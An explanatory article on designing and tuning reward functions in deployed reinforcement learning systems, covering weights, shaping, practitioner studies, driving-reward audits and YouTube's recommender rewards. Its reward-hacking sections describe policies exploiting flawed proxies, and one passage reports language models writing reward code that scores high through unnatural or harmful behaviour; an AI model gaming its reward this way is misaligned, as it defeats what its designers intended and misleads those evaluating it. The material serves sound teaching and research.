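# How engineers tune reward functions in deployed reinforcement learning systems

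## What a reward function is and what engineers change in it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score, called the reward. The formula or model that produces the reward is the reward function. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to recommend videos, cool buildings, lay out computer chips, trade shares, control robots and train large language models (the systems behind chatbots). In each case someone had to decide what to include in the score and how much weight to give each part. Training pushes the program towards whatever scores well, including behaviour nobody intended. Much of the engineering is therefore checking whether the score matches what people wanted and changing the reward function when it doesn't.

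### The loop and the discounted sum

At each step the program receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. It then receives a new state and a reward, which is always a single number, and the cycle repeats. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, gives the example of a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that makes a useful chemical. The state is the sensor readings plus a list of what is in the vat, the actions are target temperatures and stirring rates, and the reward might be the rate at which the chemical forms. The policy is the learned rule that picks an action in each state. Training changes the policy but not the reward function, because the reward function defines the task.

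Training aims at more than the next reward. It tries to maximise the return, a discounted sum of all the rewards to come, averaged over whatever chance is involved:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Only the next reward counts when γ is 0, and distant rewards count almost in full when γ is close to 1. A task with a natural end, such as a game or a car journey, can do without discounting, but in a task that runs indefinitely the undiscounted sum of rewards could be infinite.

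The discount factor, γ, sets the time horizon. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give the example of a car that makes a decision every tenth of a second. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives 2.2 seconds later keeps only a tenth of its value. The same loss takes 23 seconds at 0.99 and nearly four minutes at 0.999. So even at 0.99, a collision a minute away has almost no effect on what the car learns. Knox also shows that changing γ can change which policy is best, even when the rewards stay the same. If one choice gives a reward of 1 immediately and another gives 2 a step later, the first is better only when γ is below 0.5.

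The scope of the task also affects what behaviour a reward function produces. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, point out that "minimise travel time" produces very different driving depending on whether the task is to stay in a lane, get through a contested junction or cross a city.

### A weight is an exchange rate

Reward functions commonly take the form of a weighted sum:

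reward = w₁ × term₁ + w₂ × term₂ + …

Each reward term measures one thing, such as energy used or minutes watched, and is multiplied by a number called its weight. The weight is negative when the term measures something engineers want less of.

Suppose a firm runs delivery robots and sets the reward at deliveries per hour minus w times collisions per hour. Policy A makes 10 deliveries an hour with 0.2 collisions, and policy B makes 8 with 0.02 collisions. A scores 10 − 0.2w and B scores 8 − 0.02w, so A scores higher only while w is below about 11.1. Leaving the robot parked always scores zero.

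| w | Policy A | Policy B | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 0 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 0 |
| 500 | −90 | −2 | 0 |

Moving from B to A brings two more deliveries an hour and 0.18 more collisions, so the figure of 11.1 is the number of extra deliveries per extra collision. A firm that picks w = 5 implicitly treats one collision as equal in weight to five deliveries. The effect of changing w is uneven. Raising it from 1 to 10 makes no difference to the choice between A and B, going from 11 to 12 reverses it, and above 400 a robot that never moves scores highest.

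Multiplying every weight in a reward function by the same positive number leaves the ranking of behaviours unchanged, a fact Shi and Knox (2026) use in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*. Only the ratios between weights matter, so a reward with five terms involves four choices. Adding a constant to the reward at each step, however, can change the ranking. If a maze task gives −1 per step until the exit, adding 1 to every step removes the penalty for taking longer.

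The weights also determine how much risk is worth taking. In one of Knox's examples, a successful drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which beats staying parked. The break-even point is one crash in six trips. Hardly anyone would accept a car that crashed on even one trip in ten, although −50 looks severe against +10. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) call the break-even probability an indifference point and recommend comparing it with the risk that people actually tolerate.

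Another suggestion is to price every term in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. There is precedent for this even with the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life, a figure for pricing small reductions in that risk, at $11.6 million in 2020. Someone still has to judge what each term is worth, but others can see that judgement and dispute it. Engineers more often set weights by trial and error.

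### Terms, proxies and outcome measures

Engineers choose the terms of a reward function before they set the weights. Shi and Knox start from a list of aims and ask why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways to save time, so trip duration can cover both. Leaving an aim out is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero, so a car whose reward covers progress but not comfort may well learn to brake and accelerate hard. Counting an aim twice gives it too much weight, as when one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair bills.

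Even a sensible reward term can score outcomes in a way that doesn't match people's preferences. Knox and colleagues consider rewarding a car for the fraction of the route it completes. A service that always drops passengers off halfway would then score the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though most passengers would much prefer the second service.

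The outcome measure is what engineers want and check separately, such as whether subscribers still value a service months later. It is often too slow or expensive to use as the reward, since training may need millions of scores. Engineers therefore build the reward from a proxy, a quantity that is quicker or cheaper to measure and that they expect to move with the outcome measure. Where no formula will do, as with the quality of a written answer, they can train a second model, called a reward model, and use its predictions as the reward. It predicts how a person would judge the answer, or how the answer should be judged under a written standard. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, usually works like this.

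Engineers can check the proxy on a live system with an A/B test, in which they assign different versions to different users, days or sites and compare the outcomes. If a fault still gets through, a company may write a post-mortem describing the failure, its cause and the repair.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward without serving the purpose engineers wrote it for. If the delivery firm counts doorstep scans as deliveries, scanning one parcel five times is reward hacking. Knox and colleagues object that the term unfairly blames the learner for correctly optimising a flawed formula. That seems right, but the term is still in use.

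How good does a proxy have to be before this cannot happen? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is a policy's expected return. Switching from π to π′ improves the proxy and makes the real result worse. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic gives 1 for the attic alone and 0 for the bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner values at 2. Rewarding the attic and the bedroom happens to be safe, because no set of rooms that scores higher on that proxy is worth less to the owner.

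Skalse and colleagues proved that when the set of policies includes every possible random mixture of actions, a proxy reward can be hacked unless it ranks all policies the same way as the true reward, or one of the two functions gives every policy the same score. Their standard is very strict, since one pair of policies that the two functions rank in opposite order is enough, even if training never goes near it. They concede that this weakens the practical conclusion. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a definition closer to an engineer's concerns, in which reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy does worse on the true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. For a deployed system, the natural base policy is the one it replaces, which is also the usual comparison in an A/B test.

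The problem is harder to catch because it can appear late in training. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward collapsed as the proxy kept climbing. Engineers checking halfway through training would have found nothing wrong. For a gameable proxy, Shi and Knox suggest using several different proxies, chosen so that an agent could game all of them at once only by behaving close to the way the designers wanted. The drawback is that engineers must set a weight for every extra proxy.

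### Penalties and constraints

A penalty is a negative term inside the sum, so the other terms can outweigh it. A constraint is a limit that engineers enforce separately from the reward, so no amount of reward can offset a violation. If further training of the delivery robots with w = 20 found a policy that made 20 deliveries an hour with 0.5 collisions, that policy would score 10 against B's 7.6, despite colliding 25 times as often. A constraint of at most 0.05 collisions an hour would rule out both that policy and A.

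A second weakness of penalties, described by Lambert and colleagues, is that designers find it hard to anticipate where along a path the crucial action will come, and so which step to penalise. Constraints have drawbacks too, because someone has to choose the limit and the system has to detect and stop any action that would break it before that action is taken.

### Shaping

Some rewards come too rarely to learn from. A robot that earns 1 for leaving a maze and nothing before that may wander for a long time without any sign of whether it is doing well. Shaping adds reward for intermediate steps to make learning faster, but it can easily teach the wrong behavior. Sutton and Barto advise using the reward to specify what the designer wants, not how to get it. A chess program that earns reward for taking pieces may learn to take them even when doing so loses the game.

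Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on a 1999 paper of the same name, gives the example of a bicycle that receives a reward of −1 for every step and 100 at the goal. To speed things up, the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so going back and forth forever collects more reward than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had a similar problem in 1998. They rewarded a bicycle-riding program for heading towards the goal but didn't punish it for heading away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

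The repair comes from the 1999 paper itself, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. Then let the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ be

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

On the bicycle, a step forward now gains 3 and a step back loses 3, so a round trip earns the same total reward as before. In general, the potentials cancel when one adds up the discounted extra rewards along a path, because each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. Only minus the potential of the starting state remains, and this is the same for every policy. Shaping therefore leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, and the same policies are optimal with or without it. In tasks without discounting, the proof also requires that every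 policy eventually reach an end state, with a potential of zero there. Ng and colleagues showed that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other addition may make an inferior policy score highest unless one assumes more about the task.

The guarantee concerns only which policy is best, not whether the original reward was any good or which policy a finite training run will find. Much practical shaping does not qualify for it because, as *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) observes, such shaping often consists of bonuses for particular events. For these cases, Knox recommends writing the true reward first, keeping the shaping in a separate function, and plotting both returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the true one falls, the shaping is at fault. Shaping can also be temporary. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision weight,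 so that an unskilled policy still learns to drive, and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

### Where the rewards come from

The same reward formula can train different policies depending on where its numbers come from. Some systems learn live, updating the policy from the rewards it receives in the world. The policy then affects the data that later versions learn from, and people respond to it too. Lambert and colleagues give the example of a news recommender that maximises clicks and so leads editors to write clickbait headlines, a harm the reward doesn't measure.

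Other systems learn from logs, the records of what an earlier policy did. This avoids experimenting on users, but the logs hold rewards only for actions the earlier policy took, so the value of any other action must be estimated. Still others train in a simulator before release, which is cheap and safe but makes the reward depend on the simulator's accuracy. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah. A stronger training method produced a cartwheel so effective that it broke the simulator. Engineers may therefore change a system's behaviour as much by correcting the simulator or changing which logs they use as by altering a reward weight. In all these cases, a system counts as deployed once its policy makes decisions for real users, machines or markets.

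Some ranking systems, including the feeds at Facebook and X, have used weighted predictions. These systems are not strictly reinforcement learning, because no policy learns to maximise a long-run sum of rewards. They rely on supervised learning, which Sutton and Barto's opening chapter, *Introduction*, describes as learning from labelled examples. Models predict how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it or share it. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight that engineers have set by hand, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. The weights still act as exchange rates between user actions. If a reply carries ten times the weight of a like, one expected reply adds as much to a post's score as ten expected likes.

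## What studies of practitioners found

Most engineers design reward functions by trial and error. They train a policy, watch what it does, adjust the reward and train again. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. To see how well the method works, the researchers also recruited 30 people and watched them use it.

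### Thirty experts and a toy task

The task, called Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each run lasts 200 steps. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings, and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

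"Expert" here meant anyone who had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed an in-depth course. Of the 30 experts, 17 were PhD students, one was a postdoctoral researcher and 12 were master's students or advanced undergraduates.

A simple reward of 1 for any step without hunger and 0 otherwise was correct, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants added shaping, usually some reward for not being thirsty. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well on the real goal as the best policy possible. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With them in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53% of the participants had written a reward that ranked the wrong behaviour first in at least some layouts.

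One participant assigned a reward of −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Under this reward, the best policy is to stay by the water and go hungry, even though the order of the values looks sensible. An agent that keeps drinking and never eats collects about 0.5 a step indefinitely. Food in the opposite corner is nine steps away even on the smaller of the study's two grids, and the chance of getting there before thirst returns is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so leaving the water to eat isn't worthwhile.

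The researchers asked participants to think aloud, and the transcripts suggest why this kept happening. About 83% chose reward values by ranking the four conditions from best to worst. But rewards add up over time, so an agent can earn more from a mediocre condition that lasts than from a good one that is hard to reach. Only 30% of participants mentioned anything like this.

### Fitting a reward to one algorithm

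Trial and error has a second weakness, which is that the engineer only ever sees the reward working with one learning algorithm at a time. Booth and colleagues call a reward r₁ overfit to a set of learning conditions D₁ (an algorithm, its settings and an environment) if there is another reward r₂ such that

M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) while M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D),

where D is the wider range of conditions and M is the average performance on the real goal. In other words, r₁ wins where the engineer tested it and loses elsewhere.

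To see how common this is, the researchers trained agents on 5,196 versions of the four-number reward and ranked the versions by results. They then changed one setting and ranked the versions again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. In a smaller test with 107 of the participants' own rewards and four algorithms, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

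The discount-factor result is the least surprising of these, because changing the discount factor can change which policy is best. The learning rate and the algorithm affect only how the agent learns, yet changing them still produced almost unrelated rankings.

To measure overfitting in the participants' own work, Booth and colleagues took the 22 people who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layouts, and reran every reward each person had tried on three standard algorithms. They counted a person as having overfit if an earlier reward beat the final one on any of the three algorithms by more than 20,000 hunger-free steps over 5,000 runs. By this measure, 15 of the 22 (68%) had overfit. Under one algorithm, one person's discarded reward averaged 138,092 hunger-free steps and their submitted reward averaged 1,031.

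That threshold is fairly low, at four steps in each 200-step run. The researchers also left out the algorithm each participant had chosen, so the test can't separate overfitting from picking the worse reward. The 68% is best read as the share of participants who dropped a reward that would have served them better under some other algorithm. A team that switches to a new learning algorithm may need a new reward, and a comparison between the old algorithm and the new one may favour whichever the team used for tuning.

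### An audit of published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues instead audited finished work. They covered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and examined ten closely, often writing to the authors for missing details. They applied eight checks to the rewards. A reward that fails any of the first four checks in this table has a fault, and failing one of the others is a warning.

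| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Shaping with no guarantee that it is safe | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; none of the 8 examined closely offered a guarantee |
| Ranking that people would reject | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | All 9 rewards |
| Loophole a policy can learn | One mild case, a racing car that hugs the centre of the track |
| Missing outcomes | No count |
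| Outcomes counted twice | No count |
| Tuning by trial and error | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 papers |

The shaping terms were mostly rules of thumb about good driving. One paper's reward function, for instance, penalised every lane change, which discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

The risk check turns a reward function into a crash rate. It compares three drives: one that reaches its destination, one that goes well until it crashes halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Let G be the total reward for a drive and p the share of trips that succeed. Driving and staying parked score the same when

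G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Suppose a success scores 10, a crash −10 and staying parked −5. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected score when p, the probability of success, is 0.25, or one success for every three crashes. If the route is 1 km long and crashes happen halfway along it on average, the car covers a third of a kilometre on successful trips for each crash, plus half a kilometre on the trip that ends in the crash. That makes about 0.83 km per crash, and any policy that crashes less often than this scores higher on average than staying parked.

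The strictest reward in the audit belonged to LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. It subtracts 0.1 for every tenth of a second and 0.1 for each acceleration, and its crash penalty rises with the square of the speed. On a 40-metre route, a success scores about −31, a car that sits still until the two-minute limit scores −120, and a crash scores about −2,342. The paper's appendix gives the crash score as −515.71, which omits the speed term, but the final result matches −2,342. Driving and sitting still have the same average score when the probability of success is (2,342 − 120) ÷ (2,342 − 31) ≈ 0.962, or about 25 successes per crash. Counting half a trip for each crash, that is 1.02 km per crash, or about 1.6 crashes per mile, which Knox and colleagues estimate is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. A reward for turning at junctions broke even at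 0.11 km per crash, or roughly one crash for every five successful turns.

The other seven rewards have no break-even point, because even the drive that ends in a crash outscores the parked car. For example, a reward from CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway scores 501 and a parked car scores 0.

The LeTS-Drive figure depends heavily on penalising the parked car for two minutes of waiting. If the car were instead treated as never switched on, it would score 0, more than the −31 for a successful drive, so the reward would never favour driving. The finding about the other seven reward functions is more reliable, because they all give the half-finished drive a positive score. The auditors also ignored discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. A low crash penalty may be deliberate, to encourage an unskilled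 policy to move. But none of the eight closely examined papers that used shaping separated it from the true reward, so readers couldn't tell which parts were training aids and which reflected what the designers wanted.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that people have to apply the eight checks by hand, and that nobody can go through every situation in which a reward might encourage bad behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. It calls for automatic checks instead.

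### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a number that engineers can compute before training anything, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the record of one run, from the first state to the last. The method goes like this:

1. Collect a varied set of trajectories.
2. Ask the stakeholder, the person whose preferences matter, to rank them.
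3. Add up the discounted reward for each trajectory and rank them by the totals.
4. Go through the pairs and count P, those that both rankings put in the same order, and Q, those they put in opposite orders.

The coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

(P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where X counts the pairs that tie only under the reward and Y those that tie only in the person's ranking. It runs from −1 to 1.

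In the driving example from the previous section, the reward ranks a policy that crashes on one trip in ten above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. The method can rank such mixtures of outcomes as well as single runs. Success, the risky policy, staying parked and a certain crash form six pairs. The reward's ranking matches most people's on five pairs and differs on one, which gives (5 − 1) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67.

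The single disagreement in that example is about whether to put a dangerous car on the road, but it lowers the coefficient no more than a trivial disagreement would. A high coefficient is therefore reassuring only if somebody has looked at what the disagreements are about.

The coefficient avoids the overfitting problem because it doesn't involve a learning algorithm. Rescaling the reward doesn't change it, and neither does potential-based shaping if the trajectories start from the same conditions. It also needs relatively few rankings. In Hungry Thirsty, Muslimani and colleagues found that scores from 12 trajectories closely tracked scores from 1,200.

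The researchers tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, who chose between two ready-made reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. Participants picked the one that trained the better policy 65% of the time without help, 93% with the coefficient, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the expert's ranking and the reward function's. Their workload ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, were 3.19 without help, 1.96 with the coefficient, and 1.83 with the chart as well. But the "domain expert" was simulated. The researchers ranked the trajectories by the same measure they later used to judge participants' choices, so the coefficient came close to revealing the right choice. They also didn't count the time a real expert would spend on the ranking.

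Muslimani, Du and colleagues published a second, more realistic study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, in January 2026. They asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must touch down on a pad. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips, of which participants saw 15. All participants could see the total reward their current weights gave each clip. Six of them also saw the coefficient, which was updated after every change to the weights.

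| | With coefficient (6 people) | Without (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Landings on the pad | 63% | 20% |
| Average number of weight changes | 44 | 50 |

The group with the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload. The difference in landings was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042 on a one-sided test), and the groups were tiny. The unaided group averaged 20%, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. One near-perfect reward and four useless ones would produce those figures. The reward that comes with Lunar Lander trains policies that land on the pad every time, so even the group with the coefficient fell well short of a known solution.

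Forty-four rounds of adjustment is still a lot of work, so Muslimani and colleagues also had a program fit the weights directly to the expert's 148 judgements. The resulting policies landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as well as the assisted group's policies.

### From aims to weights

These tools help people adjust a reward function they already have. In August 2026, Shi and Knox described a procedure for writing one from scratch, intended for people with no training in reinforcement learning.

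The designer first reduces the list of objectives to basic ones, as described in the previous section, then finds a measurable quantity for each, such as peak acceleration for collisions.

The designer next chooses the reward terms, because the list of measurements is usually too long and some measurements cause others. The designer draws a diagram of causes and gives every measurement a cost, such as the expense of collecting it. A measurement counts as covered if it is in the reward or if all its direct causes are covered. A standard algorithm then finds the set with the lowest total cost that covers everything. This should prevent double counting, but it is in slight tension with the first check in the driving audit, because rewarding a cause in place of its effect is close to rewarding a method in place of a result.

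The last step is to set the weights, using a series of choices between hypothetical trips. Suppose a passenger prefers a 34-minute trip with two hard stops to a 30-minute trip with four. Avoiding two hard stops is then worth at least four minutes, so one hard stop must count at least as much as two minutes of travel. The next question might test whether a stop counts as much as five minutes. Each question is chosen so that the answer rules out roughly half of the remaining range of possible weights. For a fixed precision, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of terms in the reward function.

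Each question falls inside the range that earlier answers left open, so the answers can never contradict one another. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but it also means that a careless answer goes unnoticed and permanently excludes the right weights.

Their paper contains proofs but no experiment, and no one was questioned for it. The closest test is in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026). Their related method also derives terms first and then learns weights from choices between imagined trajectories. They tried it on simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, with two target rewards for each. In one insulin task, a language model made the choices based on a plausible written brief. The resulting reward scored 0.85 on the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient against the true reward,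 compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward directly from the same brief. On one of the traffic tasks, the method did worse than having a language model write the reward directly. In every case, a formula or a language model made the choices instead of a person. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they don't yet know whether people can make sensible choices between imagined trajectories, some of which may be physically impossible.

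### How far the laboratory speaks for industry

None of these studies followed a company team as it tuned a live system. The participants were mostly students or researchers working alone for about an hour, and most of the driving rewards had only been used in simulators. A product team has months to work, colleagues who can object, and A/B tests, so it would probably notice an agent that never leaves the water. Knox and colleagues found no disastrous loopholes in the driving papers and suspect that trial and error had already removed them. The failure rates of 53% and 68% are therefore not reliable estimates for industry.

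The laboratory tasks were easier than real ones in other respects, because participants knew exactly what the goal was and could measure it perfectly. Booth and colleagues concede that their method wouldn't work where the goal is hard to state, which is common in practice. Even facility managers who know their buildings well have struggled to tell engineers what limits a cooling system should respect. The difficulty remains when language models do the work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that reward code they write and revise can earn high scores through unnatural or even harmful behaviour.

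In Hungry Thirsty, 11 of the 30 participants wrote a reward that worked when food and water were close together but failed when they were far apart. This is the result most likely to carry over to deployed systems. More time and testing would help only if the tests included the harder layout, and companies mostly test under ordinary conditions, which are also what their users mostly encounter.

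## How YouTube and Netflix reward long-term satisfaction

Engineers at a video service can't measure their goal as directly as participants in the Hungry Thirsty studies could. They want people to be satisfied with the service in the long run, but the service mostly records clicks and minutes watched. YouTube's published reward was first based on this kind of behaviour and later included predictions of how people would rate what they watched. Netflix also uses predictions, and its engineers have described how they decide whether a new reward is better than the old one.

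### Learning from old recommendations

YouTube chooses videos in two stages. Programs called candidate generators each select a few videos from the whole catalogue, and a separate model then ranks them. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes training one of the candidate generators by reinforcement learning. The state is a summary of the user's history, and the action is a choice among millions of videos.

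"Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System", a paper about YouTube's recommendations, gives few details about the reward. The reward reflects several kinds of user activity, and a video that the user doesn't click earns nothing. To calculate the long-term reward, the system adds up rewards over the following 4 to 10 hours.

The training method, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. It goes through past recommendations and makes each one more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. The math is valid only if the policy being trained made those recommendations. At YouTube, earlier versions of the policy and entirely different recommenders had made them. If those systems showed a video often, it appears often in the logs, so training raises its probability more often.

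Chen and colleagues demonstrated the problem with ten imaginary videos, numbered 1 to 10, where video i earns a reward of i. The old policy favoured the worst videos, choosing video i with probability (11 − i)/55. Uncorrected training in effect makes past exposure part of the reward, because it settles on probabilities proportional to a video's reward multiplied by how often the old policy chose it. That product is 10 for both the best video (10 × 1) and the worst (1 × 10), so the new policy picks each of them 4.5% of the time and mostly picks from the middle. Its average reward is 5.5, against 4 for the old policy and 10 for always choosing video 10.

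The remedy is to multiply each logged example by an importance weight,

π(a|s) ÷ β(a|s),

where π is the probability that the new policy would choose video a in state s, and β is the probability that the old one did. A video that the old policy rarely showed has a small β, so each of its few examples counts for more. YouTube no longer controlled many of the old policies, so the engineers trained a second network to estimate β. In the simulation, the corrected learner finds video 10.

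An exact correction would also multiply by the ratios for every later step, and the product can become enormous. Chen and colleagues kept only the current step's ratio and capped it at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%, possibly because a few rare videos that happened to earn high rewards had too much influence. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) revisits this trade-off by multiplying the ratios over several steps.

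Weighting can't help with a video that never appears in the logs, so YouTube picked some recommendations at random from the most likely candidates. Serving 5% of users this way and training on the results raised watch time in that group by 0.07%.

The last change accounted for YouTube showing many videos at once. The standard correction favors the single best video. If one video is worth 10, another 9 and eight others 1 each, it puts nearly all the probability on the first, leaving little for the second. The "top-K" correction stops raising a video's probability once the video is likely to appear on the page. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the resulting split between the two good videos at roughly 60 to 40.

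In live tests, the standard correction nearly tripled the share of nominations that came from outside the most-nominated videos. Watch time didn't change significantly, but users viewed 0.53% more videos, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign of greater enjoyment. The top-K correction then raised watch time by 0.85% while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%, and they also counted that as an improvement. It is hard to see how the video count can be evidence of enjoyment in one test and irrelevant in the next. Both groups in each test had the same reward function, so the tests show how much the learning method and the logs matter but not whether the reward was a good one.

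### Putting survey answers into the reward

*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, by Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, mostly at Google, changed the reward itself. They presented it at a workshop in 2021 and published a later version in 2025. The paper describes the platform only as large and commercial, but the team started from the 2019 recommender, and YouTube engineers later used their measure of satisfaction.

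They first checked whether surveys contained anything that viewing data didn't. Across more than two million interactions with a survey answer, people tended to give higher ratings to items they had finished more of, but ratings varied widely among people who had finished the same proportion. However, only one interaction in thousands has a rating. The platform offers surveys to all users at the same rate, asking them to rate something they recently watched from 1 to 5, and about 2% respond.

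The method fills in the rest:

1. A second network, attached to the policy network, learns from the survey answers to predict the probability p that a given user would rate a given item 4 or 5. It uses the policy network's summaries of the user and the item, but its own training doesn't alter them.
2. The policy starts training on engagement alone, so that poor early predictions can't spoil it.
3. Once the second network has learned enough, its predictions for everything that users watched enter the reward.

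The reward becomes

reward = engagement × f(p), with f(p) = p when p is above 0.75 and 0 otherwise.

In live tests, multiplying engagement by p alone reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase the satisfying kind, while the version with the cut-off did both. Suppose that engagement is measured in minutes watched, and that a user watches one video for 20 minutes with p = 0.7 and another for 12 minutes with p = 0.9. Multiplying by p alone gives 14 and 10.8, so the longer, less satisfying video still scores higher. With the cut-off, the longer video scores 0. Despite the paper's title, this isn't shaping in the sense of a training aid, because the engineers wanted to change which policy is best.

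Before the second network went live, the engineers tested it on users who weren't in its training data. Most survey answers are favourable, so a network could make few errors by predicting that everyone is satisfied. Counting each unfavourable answer three or five times during training gave the best results, and the engineers then rescaled the predictions to match the true mix of answers. Time spent on an item predicted satisfaction less well than the item's identity did. The user's history and context alone predicted satisfaction as well as all the item information did, and combining the two worked best.

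That result suggests that the network is partly predicting how generously a person rates things in general. With a cut-off at 0.75, a user who rates harshly may contribute almost no reward, and the policy would then learn mainly from people who are easy to please. The rescaling also doesn't correct for who responds, because it matches the predictions to the people who answered, and Christakopoulou and colleagues suspect that people answer more often about things they liked.

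The live test compared the new reward with the engagement-only one for over a month.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

The engagement figures depend on another model that predicts survey answers. It has a different design from the network in the reward, but if the survey respondents are unrepresentative, both models could be wrong in the same direction. The changes in likes, dislikes and dismissals are better evidence, because the engineers hadn't trained the satisfaction network on them.

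The paper doesn't report total engagement, so it's unclear whether people watched less overall. If satisfied and unsatisfying engagement together make up the total, the two percentages imply that the total rose only if satisfied engagement was at least 80% of it to begin with. Whether it rose or fell, the change was under 1%.

### Ranking for the whole platform

Nominating better videos achieves little if the ranking model puts them at the bottom of the page. YouTube used to rank videos with a formula that combined predictions of behaviour, as Facebook and X have done, but it tuned the formula's numbers with an automated search. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) points out that each added number makes such a formula harder to tune, which discourages engineers from adding signals or changing objectives.

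They replaced the formula with a small neural network of roughly 10,000 parameters. It takes in the same kind of predictions, along with facts about the user and the video, and estimates the long-term reward that would follow a click. The main reward is a measure of viewers' satisfaction similar to the survey-based one above. Each version learns from the small share of traffic it served itself, such as 1%, which avoids the skew that the 2019 system had to correct.

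The ranking rule assumes that a user goes down the list and, at each video, clicks, leaves or moves on to the next. The best order then comes from sorting videos by

score = p_click ÷ (p_click + p_leave) × (V_click − V_leave).

V_click is the expected future reward if the user clicks this video, and V_leave is the expected future reward if the user abandons the list. V_leave isn't zero, because someone who ignores the suggestions beside a video may still find something good through search or the home page.

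Suppose the first part of the formula is 0.8 for video A and 0.5 for video B, and V_click is 10 for A and 14 for B. If leaving were worth nothing, A would score higher, 8 to 7. If leaving is worth 6, B scores higher, 4 to 3.2, because a click on A, though likelier, is worth only 4 more than leaving, compared with 8 more for B.

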